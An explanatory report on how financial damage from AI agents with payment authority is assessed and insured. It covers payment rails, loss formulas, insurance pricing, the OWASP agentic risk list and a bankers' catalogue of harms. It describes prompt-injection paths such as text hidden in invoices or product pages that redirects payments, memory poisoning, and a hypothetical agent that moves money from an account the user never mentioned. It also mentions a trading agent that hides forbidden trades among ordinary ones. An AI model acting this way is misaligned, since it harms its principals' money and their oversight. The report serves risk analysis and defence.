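# Financial and reputational damage from autonomous AI agents: how it is assessed and which safeguards are recommended

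## What does it mean for an AI agent to have financial authority?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An agent has financial authority when it has the practical power to commit someone's money by paying, ordering, trading, transferring or agreeing to terms. An agent with the password to a bank account has this power even if the bank's terms of service or the account holder's instructions don't allow it to move money. The person or firm the agent acts for is the principal, and the company that builds the agent or its underlying model is the developer.

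Consumers have only begun to use agents this way. Meta's personal agent Muse had more than 10 million users by November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, but the meal-delivery and ride companies DoorDash and Uber had received relatively few orders from agents.

### One purchase, from request to settlement

Suppose a person asks an agent to buy wireless headphones for under $150. The agent breaks the request into steps, runs a search and opens shop pages. Software copies the text of each page into the model's input, next to the person's request. The model compares the offers and picks one. Up to this point, a poor choice costs nothing. The model then writes a structured request to a payment tool, specifying the merchant, items, amount and card. The tool, which is ordinary software outside the model, sends the payment.

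Some products put a person back into that last step, including the card wallet for ChatGPT's agents announced in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, as The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. The merchant charges the token, the bank and the network screen the payment as usual, and the charge appears on the real card. Even then, the user still needs the merchant to confirm the order, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026).

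Settlement is the last step, when the money passes from the buyer's side to the merchant's. With a card, this happens some time after the approval appears on the screen, and even after settlement the card network has a procedure for taking the money back.

### Autopay and trading programs

Autopay and share-trading programs also spend money without their owner's attention, but they follow a rule that a person wrote in advance. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body of US retail banks, contrasts the autopay instruction "Pay my electric bill on the 15th" with an agent's task, "Find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year old." The autopay instruction fixes the payee and the date, while the laptop task lets software choose the product, the seller, the time and any price below $500. The customer therefore consents in advance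 to a purchase that nobody has yet described. The paper also excludes limit orders and stop-loss orders from its definition because they carry out a rule about price without making any judgement.

In *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), Hui Gong of University College London distinguishes AI agents from trading algorithms. A trading algorithm usually runs one strategy on one venue, within a single institution and under that institution's risk controls. An agent may buy data, analysis and execution from three different services. Rule-based programs can also lose money very fast, but an engineer can read the rule beforehand and work out what the program will do at a given price. Nobody can work out in advance how a language model will interpret a request for "the best laptop".

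### A definition, and four levels of autonomy

The most exact definition comes from Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on agents in commerce, written mostly at Nanjing University. Software that runs on one or more language models is an autonomous financial agent if it meets four conditions:

1. It keeps a persistent state that includes financial assets or means of payment, such as a wallet, an account or delegated card credentials.
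2. It plans and executes financial transactions independently.
3. It operates without a person's approval of each transaction.
4. It interacts with outside systems, among them payment networks, exchanges, blockchains and other agents.

This leaves out chatbots that advise on money but cannot transact, "co-pilot" tools that wait for a person to confirm, and trading bots with fixed rules. It also leaves out the first version of ChatGPT Wallet, which does not meet the third condition. That may change, as The Paypers reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to set spending limits, categories or time periods and to approve purchases in advance.

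Gong's wider test is whether a system can initiate or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority. A simple script that controls a wallet may therefore qualify, while a clever customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not. For a study of losses, this test is probably better on the question of approval, because an agent that chooses the seller and fills in the amount can still cause a bad purchase if a person approves it without reading.

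Mao and colleagues also sort agents by how much a person still does. An everyday case for each level is easy to supply.

- Level 0, advisory: the agent analyses and recommends, and a person takes every action. A chatbot compares electricity tariffs and its user switches supplier by hand.
- Level 1, supervised: the agent carries out types of transaction that a person approved beforehand, within strict limits, and a person decides the exceptions. A shopping agent reorders paper towels from one shop for up to $20 and asks about anything else.
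- Level 2, delegated: the agent executes a broad range of transactions within a policy, and a person reviews them from time to time. An agent pays the household bills as they arrive, and the account holder looks through the statement at the end of the month.
- Level 3, fully autonomous: a person sets only goals and constraints. An agent invests someone's savings for retirement and buys and sells as it sees fit.

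The levels measure supervision, not the amount of money at stake. A Level 3 agent with $50 in a prepaid wallet can lose only $50, while a Level 1 agent in an accounts department can pay a forged $50,000 invoice if it resembles an approved type.

### Which payments can come back

How much of a mistaken payment the principal recovers depends first on the payment rail, the network that carries the money. The Consumer Bankers Association compares the main ones:

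| Payment rail | Settlement | Chargeback rights | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks | Delayed | Yes | Yes |
| ACH (US transfers between bank accounts) | Delayed | Limited | Limited |
| Buy now, pay later and similar credit | Varies | Fragmented | Varies |
| Stablecoins, including x402 | Instant | None | No |

Stablecoins are digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, and x402 is a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web service in stablecoins when it requests the service. The association's members issue the cards and hold the accounts, so they have a reason to emphasize the faults of newer payment systems. But the association cites x402's own white paper for its claim that payments made through the protocol can't be reversed.

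A "yes" in the table is a weaker protection than it looks. A chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after a dispute, often moves the loss to the merchant rather than eliminating it. The customer also needs grounds for the dispute, and the association itself says it is unclear, at best, how the rules on unauthorised card payments apply once a customer has handed the card to an agent. On the rails without reversals, the recipient can still choose to send the money back, and an honest shop may do so.

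### Six routes to the money

The crudest way to give an agent financial authority is to share a bank username and password with it. The agent then logs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can do on that site. US banks found such agents in customer accounts in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* gives a hypothetical case in which a user asks for a purchase on a card that has no credit left, and the agent completes it by moving money from another account the user never mentioned. A transfer between the customer's own accounts is easy to undo, but whether a transfer to a stranger can be undone depends on the payment system, and the customer may get little help from the bank. Bank of America tells customers who share their credentials that they are responsible for the resulting activity, according to the National Law Review's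 *Privacy Tip #514*.

A permissioned data connection gives the agent much less authority. The customer authorises a link, often through an intermediary, and the agent receives account data. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) describes how Muse uses Plaid, a company that passes financial data from banks to apps, to help users analyse their spending. If the link is read-only, the agent can see balances and purchases but cannot move money. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, offered banks read-only access as a compromise, and in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* he called full write access with the user's credentials "a different risk category". The bank's own settings have to impose the read-only limit. The broker Charles Schwab is developing a connection through the Model Context Protocol, a common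 standard for linking AI applications to outside tools, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the standard does not by itself make a connection read-only.

Agents can also pay from a bank account without a card. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* reported that an agent in a British trial bought nine pizzas this way. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that the rules for disputing such "pay by bank" purchases vary in the United States.

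An agent given a card or account with its own limit can spend only up to that limit, which may be very tight. When OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, Stripe's token worked for one merchant and one cart total, according to Finextra's *OpenAI and Stripe team on ChatGPT payments*. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported that Visa's later plan for ChatGPT ties the card credentials to a specific agent. These payments run over the card networks, so the cardholder keeps the right to dispute a charge for, say, defective goods. An account that holds only a month's shopping money is a simpler way to cap losses, but transfers out of it are harder to recall than card payments.

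Inside a company, an agent may work in the payment system itself, sometimes with its own login, as an employee would. By mid-2025, the bank BNY had an agent that validated payment instructions, and it restricted the agent's access to company information, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium said that logistics firms and heating and cooling contractors were already using AI in the back office to manage payments to suppliers. Depending on the role the firm assigns it, such an agent may only check invoices, or it may release the money. Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the payment rail and on whether the supplier is real.

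The last route is the private key to a crypto wallet, the secret number that makes a blockchain payment valid. Control of the key is called custody. Mao and colleagues report that in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, the model may control the key directly or hold delegated authority to sign. An agent with the only key to an ordinary wallet can send everything in it to anyone. No bank reviews the payment, and the network will not reverse it.

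### Prompt injection, and why a wrong payment is worse than a wrong answer

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. It works because the model receives the principal's request and the content of a web page as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell commands from information. For example, a seller could hide a line in a product page instructing shopping agents to ignore cheaper offers. Mao and colleagues list other places an attacker can plant such text: news articles, social media posts, crypto token names, transaction memo fields and messages from other agents. A chatbot that reads such text may give a strange reply, but an agent with authority to pay can be made to send the attacker money.

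An agent can also make a bad payment with no attacker involved. As Gong puts it, a trading signal can be wrong without immediately transferring assets, whereas a payment instruction changes rights and obligations. A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if a person believes it and acts on it, and that person can notice the error first. When an agent has financial authority, a person reviews the payment only after it is made, if at all.

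Speed and repetition then multiply the error. The Consumer Bankers Association imagines a customer who asks for five apples and receives five pounds of them, about 20. One such order is a nuisance, but an agent that misreads an instruction once will often misread it the same way on the next order, and thousands of customers may use the same agent. The exposure is the most that can be lost before someone notices and stops the agent, and for a repeated error it grows with every payment. If an agent overpays by $40 on each of three orders a day and its principal checks the account once a month, the overpayment reaches $3,600 over the 90 orders between checks. The principal could try to dispute card charges, but would recover stablecoin payments only if the sellers decided to return the money.

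## How do analysts estimate the damage an agent could do?

The $3,600 overpayment could be calculated by multiplication because the example gave the size of the error and how often it happened. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a payment card doesn't know either figure. Analysts estimate the damage with a threat analysis, a structured account of what could go wrong, how it could happen, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They name the stages differently, but the procedure usually has five steps. This section illustrates them with an imaginary firm whose agent pays supplier invoices from a bank account.

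1. List what can be lost. The firm has the money in the account, any credit line attached to it, the banking login, its suppliers' bank details and its suppliers' goodwill.
2. List what the agent may do. It can read the inbox, edit suppliers' bank details and release payments of up to $2,000. This list has to come from the permissions in the software, since the agent's job description may not mention editing bank details at all.
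3. Mark where untrusted material enters. Anyone can send the firm an email or a PDF invoice, so the agent reads text that strangers wrote.
4. Trace paths from entry to loss. A forged email asks for a change of bank details, the agent makes the change, and the next genuine invoice pays the forger. The path exists only if every step in it is possible. Some paths need no forger, such as one that begins with a misread decimal point.
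5. Rate likelihood and impact, once before safeguards and once after. If an employee phones the supplier before accepting new bank details, the forged email is less likely to succeed, but a success costs as much as before. A lower payment cap reduces the cost and leaves the likelihood alone.

The agent may not be the only party with access to a firm's money. Gong describes a chain in which a firm delegates to an agent, the agent relies on a model, a data provider and a wallet operator, and each of those depends on other companies' software. An analyst who checks only the agent's own permissions will miss what the others in the chain can do with that money.

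Analysts often score likelihood and impact from one to five and multiply the scores. A weekly nuisance (5 × 1) then gets the same score as a once-in-a-century loss that closes the firm (1 × 5). Estimating damage in money avoids this problem but requires numbers that few people have.

### A survey, a symposium and a simulation

Mao and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Web of Science with 23 phrases and found 1,373 records, or 1,237 without duplicates. They kept 37 and rejected 1,192, which leaves eight unexplained. They found another 105 works by following up references and by hand-picking documents that scholarly databases index badly, such as protocol specifications and industry reports. About three-quarters of the evidence therefore depends on what the team knew to look for. That is a reasonable way to study a field recorded largely in technical documentation, but a second team would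 probably end up with a different collection.

They then divided an agent's system into eight layers, including the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of keys, settlement and legal compliance. For each ordered pair of layers, they asked whether a compromise in one could bypass the other's defences and cause harm there. The order matters because a tool that returns false prices can corrupt the model's reasoning, and corrupted reasoning can lead the agent to misuse a tool that works correctly. This gave 8 × 7 = 56 questions, which they reduced to twelve attack paths.

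Going through the pairs one by one can turn up a path that no attacker has used yet. This method is much weaker at judging likelihood, because an ingenious person can nearly always think of a way something could cause harm. Mao and colleagues count confirmed incidents, proofs of concept and laboratory experiments all as direct evidence. They mark three of the twelve paths as more speculative. In one of these, dishonest evaluators release money from escrow, where a third party holds a payment until delivery. The direct evidence listed for that path is two documents that describe escrow protocols. Mao and colleagues identify four paths as the most immediate risks, but they give no probabilities or amounts of money.

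To check the labels, two people independently assigned a starting layer and an end layer to 30 rows of data. Both people filled in both labels on only 17 rows. On those, their agreement on the pair of layers had a kappa of 0.871, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. That is high, but the 13 excluded rows may well be the hard ones. If a coder left a row blank because no layer seemed to fit, dropping the row removes a disagreement from the count. The kappa also measures only agreement on where an attack begins and ends, not whether the attack works.

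The survey also covers less than its title suggests. It deals mainly with blockchain payments and payments for web services, and leaves traditional payment rails for later work, so it contains little about disputes over purchases an agent makes with a Visa card. Its authors all work at universities and have no obvious product to defend, but security researchers earn credit for finding new attacks, and they end the survey by proposing their own defence architecture.

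The Consumer Bankers Association consulted people who would have to deal with the damage. It held two public webinars, then a two-day symposium in Washington in autumn 2025. JPMorganChase, Bank of America, Google, Stripe, PayPal and Mastercard took part, as did the Federal Trade Commission, bank regulators and the National Consumer Law Center. Participants spent a day and a half learning about agent payments, then split into two working groups to brainstorm. The association compiled their concerns into a list of possible harms to consumers, banks and merchants.

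A group like this knows things that a literature search won't find. The banks had years of experience with fraud on person-to-person payment apps, and they expected customers to call them after a bad purchase even when the bank had done nothing wrong. But participants largely agreed that companies had deployed few agent payment tools at that point, so they were mostly predicting.

The catalogue gives no likelihoods or estimates of total loss, and the sizes of its imagined losses aren't based on measurements. For example, a customer who wanted five apples receives about 20 in the main text but 500 in the summary table. Because the symposium followed the Chatham House rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, a reader often can't tell whether one bank raised a worry or all the participants shared it. The association says that the paper is its own summary and doesn't represent a consensus. As a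 bank trade body, the association also has a stake in the outcome, and one would expect it to hold the positions it does, though they may be sensible. It warns that banks may have to reimburse more disputed payments, and suggests private network rules that would bind developers and merchants as well as banks.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee how the Bank assesses AI risks to the financial system as a whole. The Bank uses scenario analysis to set out a range of plausible futures for AI investment and adoption and estimate how each would affect the economy and the main financial markets. It is also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when trading agents might all act alike and so deepen a market fall. It is adding AI scenarios to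 its cyber and operational tests of financial firms, and a taskforce of authorities and industry has already published two "severe-but-plausible" cyber scenarios for firms to test themselves against.

Scenarios can show that a system would fail under a strain that has never occurred, which records of past losses cannot do. But the likelihood of that strain has to be estimated separately, and a simulated trader behaves the way its designers built it. Breeden reports no results from the scenarios or the simulations. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet adopted agents in ways that threaten the financial system, but it expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for further work on agents in payments and markets. The Bank also surveys AI use in finance every two years with the Financial Conduct Authority. In the 2024 survey, according to Gong, 55% of reported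 uses involved some automated decision-making, and only a small share were fully autonomous. Such a survey can track how much decision-making firms automate, but it doesn't measure the resulting losses.

Breeden wrote the letter partly to reject the Treasury Committee's accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, so she had a strong reason to make the Bank's work look as extensive as possible. The Reuters report *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, as pleased with the Bank "to some extent" and perplexed by the Treasury's inertia. Neither the letter nor the report would help a household or a small firm work out how much its own agent could lose.

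### The size of one loss

For a single firm, a short formula goes a long way:

> loss = min(balance, cap per payment × payments per hour × hours until stopped) × (1 − share recovered)

The formula takes the smaller ("min") of the two amounts as the exposure, because an agent can't pay out more than it can reach. The last factor reduces that exposure by whatever the firm recovers.

Return to the imaginary firm and give it invented numbers. Its agent can pay up to $2,000 at a time, the payment tool accepts 30 payments an hour, and nobody notices a problem for six hours. If the account holds enough, $2,000 × 30 × 6 = $360,000 leaves it. The firm recovers 40% and loses $216,000. Changing one condition at a time gives these results:

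| Invented case | Paid out | Lost after 40% comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after six hours | $360,000 | $216,000 |
| Stopped after one hour | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Six hours, with a $10,000 daily cap, all within one day | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Six hours, with only $50,000 in the account | $50,000 | $30,000 |

The daily cap helps most here, but it is less effective if it resets during the incident. If the trouble starts at 9 p.m. and the cap resets at midnight, the agent can pay out $20,000, and the firm loses $12,000. With a small balance, the money can run out before anyone responds. At $60,000 an hour, the agent empties a $50,000 account in 50 minutes, so an alarm that takes two hours to reach someone does not reduce the loss.

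A firm can find some of the inputs in its own settings. The balance should include every account and credit line the agent can draw on, because an agent with a full banking login may top up one account from another. The payment rate should be the fastest the tool will accept, since a faulty agent may work much faster than usual. The time until someone stops the agent is harder to know, but a firm can measure it with a drill, ideally on a Sunday night. The share recovered is mostly a guess, but a bank is likely to find less of the money the longer a thief has it. If the agent pays in stablecoins and the recipients keep them, the share is zero and the loss in the first row is the full $360,000.

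The formula covers only money that the agent pays out. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Trust* that total loss is hard to bound in advance when an agent gets access to funds, code or credentials before anyone can check its work, because a failure may also corrupt or disclose them. They separate "fee-only" tasks, where the customer risks the price of the service, from "fund-involving" tasks, where the agent also handles the customer's money. A customer who pays an agent $2 to make slides risks $2, while one who pays the same fee to have $10 exchanged into Canadian dollars risks $12.

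The distinction is useful, but one of the paper's own examples, tax filing, doesn't fit it. The paper classes tax filing as fee-only, with the customer's exposure limited to the fee, but earlier it lists penalties, audits and legal disputes as possible results of a filing error. Both statements can be true only if "exposure" means the money handed over and excludes the damage that follows. A firm that uses the payment formula needs to estimate fines, investigation costs, staff time and lost customers separately.

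### How often, and how many at once

The formula gives the size of one loss, so a yearly estimate also needs the expected number of losses per year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm's agent reads 200 hostile inputs a year and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.01 = 2, so if each costs $36,000, the expected loss is $72,000 a year. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

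The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but someone who finds a sentence that fools an agent will send it again, to the same agent and to every other agent built on the same model. A 1% success rate measured on a fixed set of test messages is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed in the week after the first one works.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that one agent in 100 has a flaw that lets every hostile input through, and that the other 99 block everything. Across 100 firms, the average is still two successful attacks and $72,000 in losses per firm. But 99 firms lose nothing, and the remaining one suffers 200 successful attacks and loses $7.2 million, or everything it has if that is less. Each firm's chance of suffering at least one successful attack has dropped from 87% to 1%, but the firm with the flawed agent probably goes bankrupt. Because the average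 is the same in both cases, a manager can't use it to tell which one the firm is in.

Insurers therefore also look at the tail, the small share of cases with the largest losses. One measure is the 95% conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The worst five of these 100 firms are the one that loses $7.2 million and four that lose nothing, so the CVaR is $1.44 million, 20 times the average loss across all 100.

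Insuring many firms doesn't solve the problem if they can all fail together. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, model this with a common shock, such as a faulty update to a model that every customer uses. The shock occurs with probability q. In ordinary times customers' losses are separate from one another, and in a shock they all follow a worse pattern. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

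> q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a shock − average loss in ordinary times)²

Insurance usually works because the variance of the average loss per customer shrinks towards zero as the insurer signs up more customers. A shock that hits all customers at once keeps the variance from shrinking that far. In an invented example, a shock has a 1% chance of happening, and the average loss is $100 without it and $10,000 with it. The expected loss per customer is $199, but the standard deviation of the average loss settles at about $985, however many customers the insurer signs up.

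A premium based only on the average loss is then too low. When Xu and colleagues simulated an insurer, adding a heavy surcharge for the worst 5% of cases raised the share of periods in which premiums covered claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover at the higher price.

### Attempts to put a price on a task

Xu and colleagues also try to price individual jobs. Their unit is one task for one customer, together with a log of everything the agent did. Each action in the log gets a score that starts from how hard it is to undo. Reading a file scores 0, a committed financial transaction 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. They multiply this by a weighted sum of other factors, including how much the action affects and how clearly the log ties a loss to the agent, so an action that changes nothing always scores zero. A second formula converts the scores for the whole task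 into a probability, and the expected insurance claim is

> p × v × (1 − r) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here p is the probability of a claim, S the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the policy's limit and r the share of the loss that the customer agrees to bear. The factor v reduces the claim when it is unclear whether the agent caused the loss. For example, a hypothetical policy might cover a 2% chance of a $100,000 loss, with a $10,000 deductible, a $50,000 limit, r at 10% and v at 0.9. The limit caps the covered loss at $50,000, so the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $810. The expected loss is $2,000, so the customer bears more than half of it. A low premium may therefore result from narrow coverage as well as from a safe agent.

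The arithmetic is sound, but most of the inputs are assumptions. Xu and colleagues assume average assets of $250,000 for a customer whose agent runs financial operations, $35,000 for a software company and $2,000 for a customer whose agent mostly looks things up. They base the scale of losses on 31 public cases because insurers have no history of settled claims for AI agents.

Their main result is that using the log cuts the average pricing error to $569 per task, from $17,700 when every customer is charged the same. That test took place in a simulator, which drew a failure probability for each task and then generated the agent's actions from that probability with some noise added. The method was therefore recovering a number that the simulator had written into the log, and its estimates ranked the tasks almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948. It did much worse on 5,000 real logs from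 coding agents, where its score put a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical model given only the tools the agent had used reached 66%.

For prices, Xu and colleagues used 1,000 of these real logs and assigned them to the customer types. Only 41 were assigned to the financial type, and even those came from coding agents. In an audit, a second expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which is somewhat reassuring, but that expert could see the existing labels, which makes agreement easier. The reasoning behind the loss received an unqualified yes in only 53.7% of cases. Xu and colleagues say that the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses, and that their results can help compare policies but are not final insurance rates.

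One of their worked examples, a small one in an appendix, also seems to understate the rare large losses that the method is supposed to price. In it, a coding agent runs a database migration without a trial run. They put the chance of failure at 22.1% and the amount at stake at $29,200, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. They estimate the CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, at about $18,327. But if 22.1% of outcomes are failures, the worst 5% are all failures, and their average loss should be at least $29,200. With that figure, the premium would rise from $12,324 to about $15,600.

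Hua and colleagues leave the estimate to others. They propose a settlement standard in which an underwriter sets a premium before an agent receives a customer's money, but they say the standard contains no universal model of losses, and they assume the risk figures in their simulation. In their currency-exchange example, the underwriter charges 20 cents to cover $10 and holds $1 of the agent provider's money as collateral. If the underwriter kept the collateral after a failure and only wanted to break even, this premium would imply a failure rate of about 2%. The figure illustrates the procedure and isn't based on data. Two of the authors work at t54.ai, whose code repository hosts the standard, and another works at Virtuals, which runs a commerce protocol for agents, so some of them would gain if the standard were widely adopted.

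The largest sum in this literature is an estimate of the potential gains the United States might forgo without insurance for agents, rather than a loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring agents, cites the figure of about $200 billion from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a high number because it is in the underwriting business.

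*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The results are only loosely comparable, because the surveys covered different groups and "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature". But an underwriter who is too optimistic about a client's controls will set the premium too low, and insurers don't yet have settled claims they could use to correct the mistake.

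## What kinds of damage do the assessments identify, and who bears them?

An estimate of loss depends on what the analyst counts as a loss, and many published lists of agent risks mix damage with its causes. A cause makes the agent go wrong, such as a hijacked goal or a misused tool, while damage leaves someone worse off, such as missing money, a dispute, a fine or a lost customer. Suppose the imaginary firm's agent accepts bank details from a forged email and pays a $2,000 invoice to a thief. The email is the cause, and the damage is the $2,000, the hours staff spend tracing it and perhaps a late fee, because the real supplier hasn't been paid.

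A misread account number could cause the same $2,000 loss as a theft, and one forged email can lead to a lost payment, a data leak and a lawsuit. An analyst therefore can't match causes to losses one to one. Engineers need to know the causes so they can block them, while insurers and customers need to know the resulting losses.

### Ten causes from OWASP

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community, led by a nonprofit foundation, that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Top 10 lists have become a common baseline in security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. In December 2025, OWASP published a Top 10 list for applications built on agents. The definitions below follow the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), and the payment examples are invented.

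1. Agent goal hijack: malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do. Text in an invoice makes the agent pay a different account.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully. It sends a refund to someone who never bought anything.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it inherited. Logged in as the finance director, it approves its own payment.
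4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a compromised tool, prompt or plugin changes the agent's behaviour. A currency plugin swaps in a thief's wallet address.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code. A script copies the key to the firm's crypto wallet.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false stored information affects later behaviour. The agent remembers a thief's account as the landlord's and pays the rent into it.
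7. Insecure inter-agent communication: agents accept messages without checking who sent them. A fake supplier's agent announces new bank details.
8. Cascading failures: one agent's error spreads to others. A stock-counting agent drops a zero, and a purchasing agent orders goods the firm already has.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: people rely too heavily on what an agent tells them. A clerk approves a forged invoice that the agent described as routine.
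10. Rogue agents: a compromised or misaligned agent does harm while appearing legitimate. A trading agent hides a forbidden trade among ordinary ones.

All ten entries are causes of damage, and they overlap. For example, a forged invoice might change an agent's goal, the agent might misuse the payment tool, and a clerk might trust its explanation. This event falls under entries 1, 2 and 9, but the firm loses only one payment. Adding up a separate loss estimate for each entry would count that payment three times.

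In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's launch announcement, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that these risks are not theoretical. They name an example for six of the ten entries, including EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. They name none for abuse of credentials, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. None of the ten descriptions mentions a payment or a sum of money, so the list is useful evidence of how agents go wrong but gives an insurer almost no basis for estimating losses.

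Some of the OWASP list's contributors and supporters also have a commercial interest in it. The press release (OWASP, 2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. But one of the list's leaders works at the security company Tenable, and the release prints praise from companies that sell security for agents, including Zenity, Lasso Security and HUMAN, which uses its quotation to advertise a product. Such firms probably see more attacks than anyone else, but they also earn more when customers worry about attacks.

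OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer guide to 17 threats, mentions damage only in its descriptions and scenarios. In one scenario, an attacker keeps feeding a travel-booking agent a false pricing rule until it treats chartered flights as free and books them without payment. In another, false refund rules enter the shared memory of several customer-service agents, and the company faces financial losses and customer disputes. Another agent trades on confidential merger plans, in breach of insider-trading rules. A single sentence about deceptive agents lists fraud, unauthorised transactions, illicit purchases and reputational damage, without identifying who would bear them.

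Untraceability, one of the 17 threats, makes losses harder to detect and recover, but is neither a trigger nor a loss itself. If an agent keeps poor records, its owner will discover a theft later and have less evidence for recovering the money.

### The banks' catalogue

The Consumer Bankers Association's catalogue of harms comes closer to a list of damage. It groups banks' and merchants' losses mostly by kind, but customers' losses by cause, so examples of what customers lose are spread across several headings. Some of these losses are purely financial. In one example, a customer asks for "the new Nikes" and the agent buys a counterfeit pair for $10,000 on a third-party marketplace. In another, an agent pays a monthly bill without noticing a suspicious charge.

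Other customers might never notice their losses. A developer could configure an agent to prefer shops that pay the developer a referral fee, even when another shop is cheaper. The customer gets the right product and has no obvious reason to complain. If, to invent a figure, the preferred shops charge $3 more on each of 50 purchases a year, no single purchase is worth disputing, but the customer loses $150 a year, and a million such customers lose $150 million.

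An agent can also follow its instructions and make every payment correctly, yet leave the customer worse off. One that looks for the lowest insurance premium may buy too little cover, which the customer may discover only after a loss such as a fire. One that manages card balances without accounting for how credit scores work may lower the customer's score and make the next loan more expensive.

Data exposure can cause harm even when no payment goes wrong. To work well, an agent may need a customer's transaction history, balances, credit record, health and insurance details, or location. Thieves could break into the agent's systems. The association also worries that the company running the agent might sell the data, keep it too long or reuse it for credit scoring.

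The association expects banks to face more reimbursements, disputes and calls. Disputes over damaged or missing goods would increase if agents bought from unreliable sellers without anyone checking. Banks might also block legitimate payments, because their fraud software may flag a purchase made far from the customer's home, and an agent may run on a server in another state. A customer who gets no useful help may leave the bank.

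Merchants could lose money on agents that buy nothing. Every visit to a shop's website uses computing capacity that the shop pays for, and agents that compare prices may visit far more often than people do. A sudden surge of orders from agents could also hurt a small shop. The association cites as a precedent a condiment maker that struggled with inconsistent batches, labelling errors and late deliveries after its sauce became popular on TikTok in 2022. People placed those orders, so the case doesn't show whether agents will cause such a surge.

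Some of the people affected never chose to use an agent. If thousands of agents try to buy the same sneakers, the price may rise or the stock run out for everybody. Agents that look only for low prices and efficient delivery may favour large merchants over small ones. The association's catalogue even includes the decline of physical shops and effects on the trade balance, which would be very hard to attribute to agents.

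The association summarizes this in a table of five risks and their effects on customers, banks and merchants. The table is most useful for showing how one cause harms each party differently. If a developer takes kickbacks, the customer gets goods chosen for the developer's benefit, the bank's reputation suffers when customers complain, and the merchant looks as if it bribes agents. But the five risks mix causes, such as misaligned incentives and operational failure, with legal liability, which is closer to damage. Some of the effects also aren't losses. A bank that can no longer see why a payment happened will find the next fraud harder to detect, but it hasn't lost money yet.

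The merchants' column may also be second-hand. The association says merchants attended its symposium, but the participants it names are mainly banks, payment and technology companies, law firms, regulators and consumer advocates, and none are retailers.

### One order of 500 apples

In the association's table, an agent buys 500 apples for a customer who wanted five. At an illustrative price of 60 cents per apple, the customer would be billed $300 instead of $3. The association expects the customer to seek redress from the agent's provider and the merchant, and probably to call the bank.

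If the grocer takes back the 495 extra apples, it refunds $297. If it can't resell them, it loses the $198 it paid for them, the cost of delivery, and the time an employee spent on the return.

If the grocer refuses a refund because it delivered what the order specified, the customer may dispute the charge. The bank then has to find out whether the customer authorised the order. If the customer wins, the chargeback takes the $297 from the grocer, which may not get its apples back. Otherwise, the customer has paid $297 for fruit that will rot. The bank pays for the investigation either way and may lose an angry customer, while the developer whose agent misread the order may pay nothing.

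Adding up the losses each party complains of would overstate the total, because the $297 the customer overpaid is the same $297 the grocer refunded. A refund cannot recover the $198 of wasted fruit, the delivery or the staff time. An analyst who wants the total cost should count these losses once, while the grocer's accountant is concerned only with the grocer's share.

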